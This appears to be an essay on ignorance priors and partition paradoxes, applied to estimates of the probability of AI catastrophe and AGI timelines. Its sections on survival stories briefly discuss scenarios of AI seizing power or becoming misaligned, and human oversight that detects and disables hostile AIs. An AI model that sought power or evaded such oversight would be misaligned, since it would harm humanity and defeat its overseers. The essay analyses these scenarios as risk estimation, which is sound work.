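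Ignorance can bring more symmetries than any one probability distribution can respect. Jaynes admitted in 1973 that von Mises's puzzle leaves so much unspecified that perhaps no distribution could respect all of its symmetries, and Norton proved that such conflicts occur. Suppose all we know about a number x is that it lies between 0 and 1. Replacing x with 1 − x swaps large values for small ones and leaves our information unchanged, so x should be as likely to fall below 0.5 as above it. But replacing x with √(1 − x²) also swaps large values for small ones, keeps x between 0 and 1, and returns the original number when done twice. By the same argument, x should be as likely to fall below 0.707 as above it. Both can hold only if x has zero probability of falling between 0.5 and 0.707. Norton's proof extends this gap to the whole range, so no distribution respects both swaps.

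We can't call replacing x with √(1 − x²) contrived without knowing what sort of quantity x is. It may feel less natural than replacing x with 1 − x, but if x is the side of a square, it changes the area from x² to 1 − x², which exchanges large areas for small ones.

### The cube factory

In van Fraassen's 1989 example, a factory makes iron cubes with sides of up to 1 metre (his were up to 2 centimetres, but the arithmetic is the same), and we know nothing else about it. If all side lengths are equally likely, the probability that the next cube has a side of at most half a metre is 1/2. Such a cube has faces of at most a quarter of a square metre, so if all face areas are equally likely, the probability is 1/4. Its volume is at most an eighth of a cubic metre, so if all volumes are equally likely, the probability is 1/8.

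Volume is the side raised to the power 3, but we could use any positive power k. If all values of the side raised to the power k are equally likely, the answer is 1/2ᵏ. With k = 7 the probability is below 1%, and with k = 1/10 it is 93%. Someone who wanted a particular probability could choose the k that produces it.

Jeffreys's rule would give the same answer on all these scales but, as with the dam, that answer depends on the data we plan to collect, so we need to know something about the measuring instrument. If the error in measuring a side is the same size for every cube, the rule makes all side lengths equally likely. If the error grows in proportion to the side length, the rule puts so much weight on tiny cubes that the probabilities no longer add up to a finite total.

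*On the Principle of Indifference* defends the principle with the example of a dial inside the factory. If the dial is marked in square metres of face area, the probability is 1/4, and we still need the principle to get that number from the markings. If we don't know the markings, we can apply the principle to them too. With side, face area and volume as the three possibilities, the probability is the average of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, or 7/24 (about 0.29).

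This is a sensible way to treat a short list of possible dials, but it brings back the problem of the finest list. If somebody adds a dial marked with the cube's diagonal, which is always the same multiple of the side, and we count it separately, the average rises to about 0.34. Without a list of dials, we have to spread probability evenly over infinitely many scales. Shackel argues that there are again many ways to do so, and that the regress never ends. *On the Principle of Indifference* replies that if the problem doesn't determine which possibilities are equal, the question may have no answer, and that there was never a guarantee of one. This saves the principle from contradiction but may leave us without a probability.

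Later work has moved towards restricting the principle of indifference. Gyenis and Rédei (2015), in *Defusing Bertrand's paradox*, read the chord problem as a proof that relabelling the outcomes can change their probabilities. Shackel's 2024 book, *Bertrand's Paradox and the Principle of Indifference*, ends with a solution in Bertrand's spirit, in which a more general principle about evidence limits where indifference applies.

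### Which quantity explains the others

According to Schwarz's *Simplicity and indifference*, the principle of indifference assigns equal probability to propositions that are alike in a certain respect, but it is hard to say which respect. Michael Huemer's 2009 paper *Explanationist Aid for the Theory of Inductive Logic* proposes that when the principle could be applied to several quantities, we should apply it to the one that is most basic in the order of explanation.

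The urn shows why this is attractive. Its contents explain the balls we draw, not the other way around, so we should spread our probability over the possible contents. A run of black balls then makes another one more likely, as it should. Huemer mainly wanted to find priors that make learning from experience reasonable. He called his proposal a partial solution to the problem of competing partitions.

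With the cubes, the answer depends on how the factory works. If a machine saws iron to a chosen length, the side explains the volume, and the probability is 1/2. If a worker pours a chosen amount of molten iron into an adjustable mould, the volume explains the side, and the probability is 1/8. We can apply Huemer's rule once we know which of these happens, but van Fraassen stipulated that we don't. The fact that we calculate volumes from lengths doesn't make length more basic in every case, because it doesn't show what the people in the factory control.

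The rule is most useful where we know the mechanism but not the values of its parameters. A dam engineer who knows that stress causes cracks and cracks cause failures has grounds for applying the rule to stresses instead of failures, which makes her prior depend partly on a model.

### Maximum entropy needs a base measure

Maximum entropy, which objective Bayesians often present as the successor to indifference, has the same problems. For a list of outcomes, it depends on the list, as indifference does. For a continuous quantity, the natural step is to replace the sum in Shannon's formula with an integral, −∫ p(x) log p(x) dx, but the value of this integral changes with the scale. Suppose someone thinks all side lengths of a cube between 0 and 1 metre are equally likely. The entropy of her beliefs is 0 when we write them in terms of side length, but log 3 − 2, or about −0.90, when we write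 the same beliefs in terms of volume. Anyone maximising entropy on the volume scale would conclude that she was claiming to know something, and would advise her to treat all volumes as equally likely.

Jaynes's remedy was to add a base measure, m(x):

H = −∫ p(x) log [p(x)/m(x)] dx

When we change from side to volume, m and p change by the same factor, so their ratio and the entropy stay the same. If we cut the range into a huge number of cells, we can think of m(x) as how densely the cells are packed near x. In the formula, each cell counts as one outcome.

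Suppose now that we know nothing except the range. We can scale m so that its total is 1, as p's is. Since log t is never more than t − 1,

H = ∫ p log (m/p) dx ≤ ∫ p (m/p − 1) dx = 1 − 1 = 0

and H reaches 0 only when p equals m everywhere. The distribution of greatest entropy is therefore the base measure itself. If we supply a measure that is uniform over sides, we get back a probability of 1/2 for the small cube, and if we supply one that is uniform over volumes, we get back 1/8.

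Adding information reduces the disagreement, but unevenly. Suppose we learn that the average side is half a metre. The probability that a side is at most half a metre is then 0.50 with the measure uniform over sides and about 0.53 with the one uniform over volumes, so the two nearly agree. But the probability that a side is below 10 centimetres is 10% with the first measure and about 1.7% with the second. An average carries little information about extreme outcomes, which catastrophes usually are, so the base measure still largely determines their probability.

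Shackel and Rowbottom (2019), in *Bertrand's Paradox and the Maximum Entropy Principle*, tested whether entropy could settle the chord problem, which Jaynes had tackled with symmetry. They considered every distribution definable on the chords, because chords have no natural measure. Entropy then has no upper limit, and infinitely many distributions tie for the highest. If these distributions disagree about the probability of a long chord, Bertrand's paradox returns. If they all agree, Shackel and Rowbottom argue, they must give one half to any such event, including a chord longer than the triangle's side, one between half a side and a full side, and one shorter than half a side. These events exclude one another, yet their probabilities add up to 3/2, as in the example of the book's colours.

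A defender can avoid this by fixing a base measure in advance, since the inequality above then puts an upper bound on the entropy. But a base measure on angles leads to 1/3 and one on distances leads to 1/2, and maximizing entropy doesn't determine which to use. Jaynes chose by looking for symmetries, which has the difficulties already described. According to Shackel and Rowbottom, Williamson is untroubled by cases with more than one answer. This is consistent, but it gives up Jaynes's requirement that identical information lead to identical priors, so it gives a skeptic no reason to accept one figure over another.

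### The clue

The gambler with the unknown die had none of these problems, because the six faces she could see determined the list of outcomes. Norton concludes more generally that we can properly assign equal priors only if we know enough to identify the right partition. He would therefore call such a prior at best a "partial ignorance prior", and he proposes representing complete ignorance by something other than a probability. He also mentions the statisticians Kass and Wasserman, who advise using scientific judgment to choose a meaningful level of detail. This is good advice, but a skeptic may disagree with the judgment.

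The forum post *On Having No Clue* gives a simple example. If we have no idea whether A or B will happen, we may say 50% for each. But if A comes in two versions, the same reasoning gives a third to each version and a third to B, so A rises to two thirds. The post concludes that "we did need a clue after all", namely a reason to divide the possibilities one way and not another. Choosing the division with equally probable parts would be circular, because the equal probabilities are what we wanted to justify.

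One reader replied that there is no contradiction, since learning that A has two versions is new information and may change someone's mind. That would be fair if everyone began with A and B and then discovered the versions. But someone else may begin with all three options, notice later that two of them could share a name, and end up with the same information. Another reader pointed out that we can usually split the option we know most about into the most parts, so it ends up with the most probability. A person who can describe a dozen ways for institutions to survive and only one way for AI to destroy them would give destruction a probability of 1/13 because of what she happens to have studied.

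## How the probability of AI catastrophe changes with the list of outcomes

The shortest list of outcomes for AI has two entries, catastrophe (human extinction or a permanent loss of control) and no catastrophe. Indifference gives each a probability of 1/2. One argument for not dividing these outcomes further is that nobody can foresee what an AI far more capable than people would do, so we have no more reason to expect survival than catastrophe.

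A colleague who knows just as little may instead list the ways a catastrophe could happen. An AI could seize power for its own ends, a terrorist could use one to design a lethal virus, or people could gradually hand over decisions until they can't take any back. With these three routes and a single entry for survival, the probability of catastrophe is 3/4. But she could also divide survival into four futures, in which the technology stalls, governments ban it, the AIs turn out friendly, or people keep hostile AIs in check. Her list then has seven entries, and the probability of catastrophe falls to 3/7, or about 43%.

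If every outcome on a list is equally likely, c kinds of catastrophe and s kinds of survival give catastrophe a probability of c/(c + s), which can be any fraction between 0 and 1. Someone who wants 1% needs one kind of catastrophe and 99 kinds of survival, and could get the 99 by counting each year in which governments might sign a treaty as a separate kind. A colleague who divides the outcomes differently can get another probability, even if the two agree completely on what might happen and on how little they know about it.

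### Four layers of safety

The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne give a more careful list in *AI Survival Stories* (2025). They ask how humanity could survive AI over the next few thousand years, while most writers on the subject ask how AI could destroy humanity. They count three outcomes as destruction: extinction, a drastic fall in population that lasts thousands of years, and AI so dominant that people can no longer make meaningful choices. They don't count AI that only holds political power.

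"AI Survival Stories" describes four ways humanity could survive. In Technical Plateau, the science is too hard for anyone ever to build extremely powerful AI. In Cultural Plateau, humanity bans the research. In Alignment, extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals keep it from destroying us. In Oversight, some AIs aim to destroy us, but people can reliably detect and disable them. The paper treats these as layers of safety, following the Swiss cheese model from the study of industrial accidents, in which every layer has holes and an accident happens only when something gets through all of them.

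To find the probability of doom, we multiply together the chances that each layer fails, given that the layers before it have failed. With T, C, A and O for the four layers, and a vertical bar for "given that",

P(doom) = P(T fails) × P(C fails | T fails) × P(A fails | T, C fail) × P(O fails | T, C, A fail)

Cappelen and colleagues calculate the probability of doom for several imaginary people. A pessimist who gives each layer a 10% chance of working gets 66%, a "moderate optimist" who gives each layer 50% gets 6.25%, and a strong optimist who gives each layer 90% gets 0.01%. Cappelen and colleagues reject the strong optimist's numbers because each layer faces serious difficulties of its own, and they conclude that the risk is significant, say at least 5%.

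The 50% in this example is someone's opinion about each layer. A person with no opinion would get the same 6.25% by applying indifference to each layer in turn. But she could easily have applied it to the four ways to survive and doom instead, which would make each of the five outcomes 20% likely. The paper's initial argument also has two premises, that AI will become extremely powerful and that if it does, it will destroy humanity. Giving each premise 50% makes doom 25% likely. These calculations cover the same futures and differ only in where we apply the principle.

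Multiplying halves also assumes that one layer's failure doesn't change the probability that the next will fail. Laplace's example of players of unknown skill shows why this can be wrong. Suppose that all four layers have the same chance of failing, r, because they all depend on how competent our institutions are, and that we treat every value of r between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Any one layer still fails with a probability of 1/2. But the probability that all four fail is the average of r⁴, which is 1/5 rather than 1/16, because each failure is evidence that r is high.

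### Dividing the last layer

Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, a commentary on the paper, argues that even someone who is indifferent about every layer should put doom well above 6.25%. If AI becomes extremely powerful, our best hope of controlling it will probably be other AI, which works only if that AI is aligned. Grossi therefore splits Oversight into methods that need aligned AI and methods that don't. Oversight matters only once Alignment has failed, and by then the methods that need aligned AI are useless. If the two kinds are equally likely, Oversight's chance of success falls from 50% to 25%, and the probability of doom is

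0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.75 = 9.375%

This is an increase of half, not the "roughly" one third that Grossi states. He then adds a third kind of Oversight, which is banning powerful AI as a crude way of controlling dangerous systems. This kind is also unavailable, because Cultural Plateau has already failed. If the three kinds are equally likely and only one can still work, the probability of Oversight is 1/6 and the probability of doom rises to about 10.4%.

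The first split doesn't hold up well when we count cases. In 100 futures where both plateaus have failed, alignment succeeds in 50. Suppose some kind of oversight also works in 50, with 25 relying on methods that need aligned AI and 25 on methods that don't. The first 25 must all be among the aligned futures. Grossi's figure of 25% requires the other 25 to be spread evenly between aligned and misaligned futures, so that oversight works in 12.5 of the 50 misaligned ones.

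But Cappelen and colleagues define Oversight as incompatible with Alignment, and Grossi says that his AI-independent kind of oversight is what they mean by Oversight. If so, all 25 of those futures are among the 50 misaligned ones, so the chance of Oversight given misalignment is again 50%, and the probability of doom stays at 6.25%. Learning that Alignment has failed rules out some methods of Oversight, but it also rules out half of the futures, and here the two effects cancel.

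Under the same reading, the three-way split lowers the risk. If the one remaining kind of Oversight can occur only in the quarter of futures where Cultural Plateau and Alignment have both failed, its overall probability of 1/6 becomes 2/3 within that quarter. Doom then has a probability of about 4.2%. Grossi also says that aligned AI would certainly make AI-based Oversight work. Taken literally, this means that AI-based Oversight occurs in all 50 aligned futures. Since he gives the two kinds equal probability, the AI-independent kind has to occur in all of the other 50, and Doom would be impossible, which he plainly doesn't believe.

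His worry makes more sense as advice to someone who has already guessed a probability. If she put the chance of avoiding catastrophe at 50% because she was picturing AI systems that watch other AI systems, she should lower it once she notices that the watchers may be misaligned too. Grossi gives the example of a castaway who could be rescued by either of two boat companies, then learns that the second may hear about her only from the first. If the first boat doesn't come, she should become more pessimistic about the second. But she has learned something about how rescues work, so the change in her probability no longer comes from ignorance.

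### Survival stories that nobody has listed

Cappelen and colleagues mention that one could add an option for "other survival stories", which philosophers call a catch-all. Grossi shows that if we are indifferent about this option too, and so give a fifth layer a 50% chance of working, the probability of doom halves from 6.25% to 3.125%. If we then discover that the catch-all contains four equally possible stories, and give each of them 50%, there are eight layers and the probability is 0.5⁸, or about 0.39%.

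We could avoid the second drop by keeping the catch-all's overall chance at 50%. Each of its four stories would then need a chance of about 16%, since 0.84⁴ is roughly 0.5. But someone who had thought of all eight stories at the start would never have given the last four an overall chance of 50%, even though she has the same information we now have.

Grossi concludes that the catch-all could take so many values that we have no sensible basis for giving it a number or even a range. At most, we can state a probability of doom conditional on whatever we assume about the catch-all. He adds that unlisted stories might interact with the listed ones, so that the failure of one changes the chances of another, and we can't account for that without knowing what the unlisted stories are.

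In his commentary *Estimating the probability of AI existential catastrophe* (2025), the philosopher Leonard Dung identifies a missing story. Many superhuman AI systems might exist at once, none of them under human control, and each might stop the others from taking over. Dung compares this to the present, in which no single human has the power to destroy everyone else and large groups find it hard to coordinate on doing so. This story hardly fits Oversight, because people aren't detecting or disabling anything.

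Dung accepts that we can make a list complete by adding an entry for everything else. But he doubts that this helps, because nobody can estimate the probability of scenarios that nobody has thought of. He argues that estimates of the probability of catastrophe built from survival stories will tend to be too high, since they leave out ways to survive, while estimates built from stories of destruction will tend to be too low. So he recommends using both, the first as an upper bound and the second as a lower bound. If the lower bound is above the upper one, at least one estimate must be wrong.

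Indifference gives inconsistent probabilities of AI catastrophe depending on which outcomes we list. Two of the destruction stories Dung mentions are misaligned AI and deliberate misuse by people. If we give the first a 50% chance, and the second a 50% chance if the first doesn't happen, the probability of destruction is at least 75%. If we instead start with the four survival stories and give each a 50% chance if the earlier ones don't happen, the probability of destruction is at most 6.25%.

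In their reply to critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accept Dung's scenario as a fifth survival story and agree that their model gives an upper bound, but they doubt that it overestimates the risk by much. They compare the model to estimating whether a friend will come to a party by listing illness, a better party and a cancelled babysitter. Something else could keep him away, but it would be odd if it did. This comparison works because friends have missed parties before, and we know their usual excuses. The model gives an upper bound only if it doesn't overstate the listed layers' chances of preventing catastrophe. A 50% chance based on ignorance doesn't meet that condition with any assurance, so the resulting 6.25% doesn't establish an upper bound.

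The three describe their list as "conceptual engineering". They chose it because it helps to explain the problem and guide action, and they don't regard it as uniquely correct. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh similarly praises it for helping us to "better partition" the events in which humanity is saved. A list can serve these purposes well without its entries being equally probable. The original paper mentions several odd ways to survive, such as repeated good luck, rescue by God or by aliens, and humans merging with AI, and treats most of them as special cases of Alignment or Oversight. Someone with informed estimates can classify them differently without changing her probability of doom. But if someone who applies the principle of indifference makes those three into separate layers, her probability of doom falls from 6.25% to 0.8%.

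### An unknown level of risk

We might try to avoid lists of outcomes by treating the risk as an unknown number, r, between 0 and 1. Our credence in catastrophe is then the average of r, weighted by how probable we think each value is. If all values are equally likely, the average is 50%. The Jeffreys prior from the dam example also gives 50%, as does any prior that treats r and 1 − r alike.

But risks vary enormously in size, and someone who has no idea whether this one is nearer to one in ten or one in a million may want to be indifferent about its order of magnitude. She then gives the same probability to the range from 10% to 100% as to the range from 1% to 10%, and so on down to some floor, a. Statisticians call this a log-uniform prior. Its density is 1/(r ln(1/a)), so the average of r is

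∫ r × 1/(r ln(1/a)) dr = (1 − a)/ln(1/a)

with the integral running from a to 1. With a floor of one in a million, ln(1/a) is about 13.8 and the average is about 7%.

| Prior over the level of risk | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | 50% | 50% |
| Jeffreys prior | 50% | 50% |
| Log-uniform, floor of 1 in 1,000 | 14% | 3% |
| Log-uniform, floor of 1 in a million | 7% | 0.1% |
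| Log-uniform, floor of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | 0.4% | 10⁻⁵⁰ |

The last row comes from a story by the blogger titotal (2024), in *[Draft] The humble cosmologist's P(doom) paradox*. A journalist asks a cosmologist for the probability that our universe is a simulation that somebody will switch off. He would like to say that he doesn't know. When she presses him, he gives a 1% chance to each tenfold range between 10⁻¹⁰⁰ and 1, and she reports that he puts the risk at 1 in 230. The arithmetic is right. About nine tenths of the total comes from the range between 10% and 100%, to which he gave only a 1% chance.

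titotal objects that this way of reasoning rewards threats that are hard to disprove. The chance of an asteroid strike this century as big as the one that killed the dinosaurs is something like one in a million, and it rests on a lot of evidence. The cosmologist has no evidence at all, yet his risk comes out thousands of times higher. In titotal's sequel, the cosmologist can switch on a device that would protect us from the simulators forever but has a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying the universe. Since 1 in 230 is worse than 1 in 1,000, he ought to switch it on, and titotal thinks he would be mad to.

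If the cosmologist had put his floor at 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ instead, the average would have been about 1 in 2,300 and he should have left the device alone. Both floors are practically zero, and he knows nothing that would help him choose between them. Vasco Grilo, commenting on the post, saw no reason to stop at 10⁻¹⁰⁰ and noted that the average approaches zero as the floor does. He suggested that the humblest view might therefore be that there is no risk. But no log-uniform prior gives that result, because without a floor its probabilities would add up to infinity. Another commenter, Will Howard, called this sensitivity to the floor a "red flag" in a prior meant to represent total uncertainty.

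Reporting the median instead, which for the cosmologist is 10⁻⁵⁰, would make matters worse. A commenter called harfe objects that the median depends on how people describe their beliefs, even when the beliefs are the same. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that a hidden bomb is set to go off. She can call this a known risk of 10%, or she can say there is a 10% chance that the risk is 100% and a 90% chance that it is zero. The average is 10% both times, but the median is 10% on the first description and zero on the second. Owen Cotton-Barratt would keep the average but change the headline to say that an expert sees a 1% chance that we live in a world where the risk is high. That would be a reason to start finding out whether we do.

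The estimate also depends on whether we apply the uniform prior to each of the four layers or to the overall risk. Suppose doom occurs only if all four layers fail, and each has its own unknown chance of failing, independent of the others. If we treat all values of each chance as equally likely, the average risk of doom is 6.25%. If we instead treat all values of the overall risk as equally likely, the average is 50%. The two priors are inconsistent because the product of four independent, uniformly distributed chances is usually small.

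### Looking for the natural list

One of the two main replies to the partition paradoxes is that we should use the most detailed list of outcomes available. We might list how many people will be alive after superintelligent AI arrives, from none to all eight billion or so. If each number is equally likely, the probability of extinction is about one in eight billion. A more detailed list has an entry for each possible set of survivors. If each set is equally likely, this is equivalent to tossing a fair coin for each person, so about half of humanity would almost certainly survive, and the probability of extinction would be 1 in 2 to the power of eight billion.

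An even finer list contains every possible state of the matter around us. The newsletter reader who pointed out that most arrangements of atoms are not humans was in effect using this list, which makes catastrophe nearly certain. But it also makes it nearly certain that every computer will disappear, and that humanity will disappear within a week even without AI. To avoid these conclusions, we need a physical model of how one arrangement leads to the next and a description of the present. As the list has become finer, the probability of catastrophe has gone from one in eight billion to almost zero and then to almost one.

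In many cases there is no finest list of outcomes. Howard suggested that we could assign a low probability to the universe riding on a giant turtle by thinking of all the other animals it might ride on. A commenter called rocks replied that such questions have infinitely many possible answers, over which no uniform prior exists. The probabilities must add up to 1, but equal probabilities would add up to zero if each were zero and to infinity otherwise.

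The second reply is Jaynes's requirement that probabilities stay the same under any change that leaves our information the same. For AI it is hard to find such a change. Swapping "catastrophe" with "survival" doesn't qualify, just as it didn't for the collapse of civilisation. Swapping Technical Plateau with Oversight doesn't qualify either, because we know different things about the two layers. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne spend much of their paper explaining that a plateau would have to happen despite the money and talent going into AI, while Oversight needs safety mechanisms that almost never fail over thousands of years.

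In 1968, Jaynes applied his method to an unknown chance r and got a prior proportional to 1/(r(1 − r)). Its probabilities add up to infinity, so it has no average unless we exclude values of r near 0 and 1, and the average then depends on where we set the limits. With a floor of one in a million and a ceiling of 99%, the average is about 25%. Raising the ceiling to 99.9999% makes it 50%.

Howard thinks that priors of this kind don't describe the cosmologist's situation. The cosmologist has heard an argument that we live in a simulation. He takes it seriously but can't tell how strong it is. Howard writes that the difficulty is "not a lack of information" but that the information doesn't come as observations from which the cosmologist could calculate a likelihood ratio. Most people who worry about AI are in the same position, since they have read arguments about goals, competition and control.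 A prior chosen as if they had heard nothing leaves out those arguments, which are their main information.

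## The rule of succession: ignorance combined with a record in which the event never happened

Someone who knows almost nothing about a danger usually still knows that it hasn't struck yet, and over how long a period. For example, people have worked on AI since 1956, and it has never wiped out humanity. Supporters of ignorance priors think such a record makes the priors useful. A uniform prior gives every level of risk the same weight, and each year without the event shifts weight from higher levels to lower ones. Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies threats to humanity's survival, described the method in a seminar at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute as a way to construct a prior for unprecedented events.

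### Laplace's formula

Suppose that an event has the same unknown chance, r, of occurring in every trial, and that the trials have no other influence on one another. Before the first trial, we treat all values of r between 0 and 1 as equally likely. We then watch n trials, and the event occurs in s of them. For any given r, the probability of this record is proportional to rˢ(1 − r)ⁿ⁻ˢ, so by Bayes' theorem our credence in that value of r is now proportional to it too. The probability that the event occurs in the next trial is the average of r under these new weights:

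∫ rˢ⁺¹(1 − r)ⁿ⁻ˢ dr / ∫ rˢ(1 − r)ⁿ⁻ˢ dr = (s + 1)/(n + 2)

Both integrals run from 0 to 1, and the last step uses the standard result that the integral of rᵃ(1 − r)ᵇ is a!b!/(a + b + 1)!. The result is the rule of succession. We get the same answer if we add two imaginary trials to the record, one in which the event occurred and one in which it didn't, and then take the frequency of the event.

After one trial, the rule of succession gives Carnap's probability of 2/3 for a second black ball. Zabell's (1989) history of the rule begins with a version that has only finitely many possible chances. If we make Carnap's assumption about a bag and draw without replacement, the formula is the same however many balls the bag holds.

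For an event that has never occurred, s is 0, so the chance that it occurs in the next trial is 1/(n + 2). To look further ahead, we need the probability that the next m trials are all quiet:

∫ (1 − r)ⁿ⁺ᵐ dr / ∫ (1 − r)ⁿ dr = (n + 1)/(n + m + 1)

The probability of at least one occurrence is whatever is left over:

m/(n + m + 1)

Laplace applied the rule to the sunrise. He took five thousand years of daily sunrises as the record and put the odds on another at 1,826,214 to 1. He added that the odds are far greater for anyone who understands what keeps the days regular. He meant the rule for a person who has only the record.

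### Extinction by AI before 2100

There are 74 years from 2026 to 2100, so m is 74. The only other input is n, the number of years so far without the event. The table gives the probability that AI causes human extinction in those 74 years. Instead of the uniform prior, the last column uses Jeffreys's prior, which puts more weight on chances near 0 and 1.

| Start of the record | Quiet years | Uniform prior | Jeffreys's prior |
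|---|---|---|---|
| Origin of *Homo sapiens* | 300,000 | 0.025% | 0.012% |
| 1956, the Dartmouth workshop that founded the field | 70 | 51% | 30% |
| 2012, the start of the boom in neural networks | 14 | 83% | 60% |
| Not yet begun | 0 | 98.7% | 93% |

All four rows describe the same history, in which the catastrophe never happened. Nearly all of the longest record predates AI, so those years were certain to pass without an AI catastrophe, whatever the risk is now. Starting the record in 1956 has the same problem, because a chess program of the 1970s couldn't have killed everyone. If the danger comes from superintelligence, as Hubinger worries, we haven't observed any relevant years.

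In that case the answer depends on how we divide the future into trials. It is 74/75 if each year is a trial and 1/2 if the whole period to 2100 is one trial.

The rule also gives inconsistent answers when applied to several dangers. Humanity can go extinct only once, so the probabilities of extinction by AI, by nuclear war and by an engineered virus cannot add up to more than 100%. Nuclear weapons date from 1945 and genetic engineering from about 1973, so the rule gives 47% for nuclear war and 58% for an engineered virus. With 51% for AI, the total is 156%.

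The rule of succession tends to overestimate the probability of unprecedented events. The forum discussion *Limitations of Laplace’s rule of succession* attributes this partly to the uniform prior, which gives the event a probability of one half in the first trial. It also questions whether the chance stays constant as the technology improves. The post *Rethinking Laplace’s Rule of Succession* objects that the uniform prior makes a chance between 0 and 0.0001 only as probable as one between 0.3456 and 0.3457, although many processes succeed only in rare cases and it is hard to think of one whose chance lies in the second range.

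### Years, months and decades

*A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) describes two hypothetical seismologists whose region has had no earthquake for ten years. Ada counts the decade as one trial and puts the chance of an earthquake in the next decade at 1/3. Byron counts each year as a trial and gets 10/21, or about 48%. They disagree because they started with different priors. Before any observations, Ada gave a quiet decade a probability of 1/2, while Byron's uniform prior over the yearly chance of an earthquake made it 1/11.

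For extinction by AI, the choice hardly matters. Counting from 1956 in months instead of years moves the answer from 51.0% to 51.4%. To see why, let T be the length of the record, t the period ahead and d the length of a trial. The formula then becomes

t/(T + t + d)

The trial length d makes a large difference for Ada, because d is 10 years and T + t is 20. For AI since 1956, T + t is 144 years, so it makes little difference whether d is a year or a month.

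Sevilla and Erdil let d shrink to zero, which leaves t/(T + t). The physicist Richard Gott derived the same formula differently. He reasoned that if we have no reason to think we are near the beginning or the end of the wait for an event, the fraction of the wait that has already passed is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The wait ends within the next t years only if that fraction is above T/(T + t), which has probability t/(T + t).

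Sevilla and Erdil would have preferred to derive the formula from a prior that doesn't change when we measure time in different units. The only such prior gives the yearly rate λ a weight proportional to 1/λ. It works well for events that have occurred at least once. For an event that has never occurred, it leaves so much weight on rates near zero that the probability of ever seeing the event comes out as zero, which they call absurd. They fix this by adding one imaginary occurrence to the record. They warn that the addition makes low rates artificially unlikely, and that the rule will "offer poor guidance" where we have good reason to expect a long wait.

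That matters a great deal for unprecedented catastrophes, because the imaginary occurrence is the only one in the calculation. We could instead keep the 1/λ prior and exclude rates below some floor. If we count from 1956, a floor of one in a million per year gives about an 8% probability of extinction by AI before 2100, and a floor of one in a trillion gives about 3%. The floor is as arbitrary here as it was for titotal's cosmologist.

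### Davidson's forecast of AGI

The most thorough use of the rule in AI forecasting concerns the arrival of AGI, not catastrophe. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) defined AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He asked what someone should believe about its arrival if they had been isolated since 1956 and had heard only how much effort had gone into AI and that nobody had built AGI.

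Davidson started with Laplace's rule. Given 64 years of failure from 1956 to 2020, it yields a 20% chance of AGI by the end of 2036. But in 1956 it would have given a 50% chance of success within a year and 91% within ten. The ten-year figure would have been 83% with two-year trials instead of one-year trials, and 99% with one-month trials. Ambitious research projects rarely succeed in their first year. Davidson argued that because the rule's initial probabilities are far too high, its estimate is still too high after 64 failures.

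His solution was to let the user choose the starting probability. If the chance of success in the first trial is 1/N, then after n failures the chance in the next trial is

E(p) = 1/(N + n/v)

Here v is the number of imaginary successes, which controls how quickly failures lower the estimate. With N = 2, setting v to 1 gives Laplace's rule and setting it to 1/2 gives Jeffreys's prior. Davidson chose v by asking which updates looked sensible. If the first-year chance is 1/100, fifty years of failure lower it to 1/600 with v = 0.1 and only to 1/105 with v = 10. He thought the first change was far too big and the second too small, so he kept v between 0.5 and 1. The other two inputs are the start date and what counts as a trial.

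The first-trial probability matters most. Davidson estimated it from four reference classes: technologies that a serious scientific field set out to build, technologies that such fields are trying to build now, inventions that transformed work and society, and famous mathematical conjectures. He called all the arguments "fairly weak" and settled on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100 per year. His best guess was 1/300, which gives about a 4% probability of AGI by 2036.

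When the initial probability is this low, the start date matters little. Counting from 2000 gives 4.8%, and counting from 1945 gives 4.1%. A much earlier date, such as 5000 BC, lowers the answer to 0.22%, but Davidson objected that a year of ancient history contained much less technological progress than a modern one. When he weighted the years accordingly, the answer rose to about 3%.

His central estimate rose to 8% when he defined a trial as a 1% increase in the total research done so far, and to 15% when he defined it as a 1% increase in the computing power behind the largest AI system. He then weighted the three kinds of trial by intuition and allowed some chance that AGI is impossible. His final estimate of the probability of AGI was 8% by 2036, with a range from 1% to 18%, and 20% by 2100, with a range from 5% to 35%.

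Davidson's method is much better than the plain rule because it uses grounds that an ignorance prior was supposed to do without. The starting probability comes from reference classes that he chose and weighted by judgment. As he acknowledges, "Different people using this framework would arrive at different results." A reader of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, a visual explanation of the method, called Davidson's method useless, arguing that work on AGI has no clear first trial to which anyone could assign a probability.

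Davidson's method excludes all evidence about how close AI systems are to AGI, a limitation he listed himself and one that events since 2021 illustrate. AI has improved enormously in that time, yet if we accept that nobody has built AGI in his sense, his best guess with calendar years as trials falls from 4.2% to about 2.6%, because six more years have passed without success and fewer remain until 2036. Under this method, progress can raise the estimate only by increasing the number of trials. Davidson's cautious assumption was that the most expensive training run before 2036 would cost $100 million, but Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in 2023 that GPT-4 had cost more than that to train. Davidson's staff page at Forethought, the research organisation where he now works, lists a 2026 article on whether data shortages would prevent an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves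 AI. That question depends on how AI research works, which his 2021 method deliberately left out.

### The most influential century

William MacAskill's *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (2019) uses an ignorance prior to argue against the view, common among people who worry about AI, that our century matters more for the long-run future than any other. MacAskill proposes that if civilisation lasts n centuries, the prior probability that ours is the most influential is 1/n. Civilisation might last long enough to put this prior between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million. Raising 1 in 100,000 to a credence of 10% takes a likelihood ratio of about 10,000, whereas a medical trial result at the usual significance threshold provides one of around 3. MacAskill thinks that informal arguments about AI could not be thousands of times stronger than such a trial result.

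Ord replied in the comments that the uniform prior was the wrong one. A century can be the most influential because something happens in it that can happen only once, such as extinction or the permanent fixing of society's values. If the chance per century is constant, such an event is more likely to come early than late. If the chance is unknown and has a uniform prior, the rule of succession applies. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 2,000 centuries without such an event, so the chance that it comes in this one is 1 in 2,002, or 1 in 4,002 with Jeffreys's prior.

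Ord then argued for measuring history by the number of people who lived through it. About a twentieth of all the people who have ever lived are alive now, so the chance rises to about 5%, or 2.5% with Jeffreys's prior. This is thousands of times higher than MacAskill's figure, and switching to this measure accounts for a factor of about a hundred. Ord admitted that choosing a prior is "a bit of an art".

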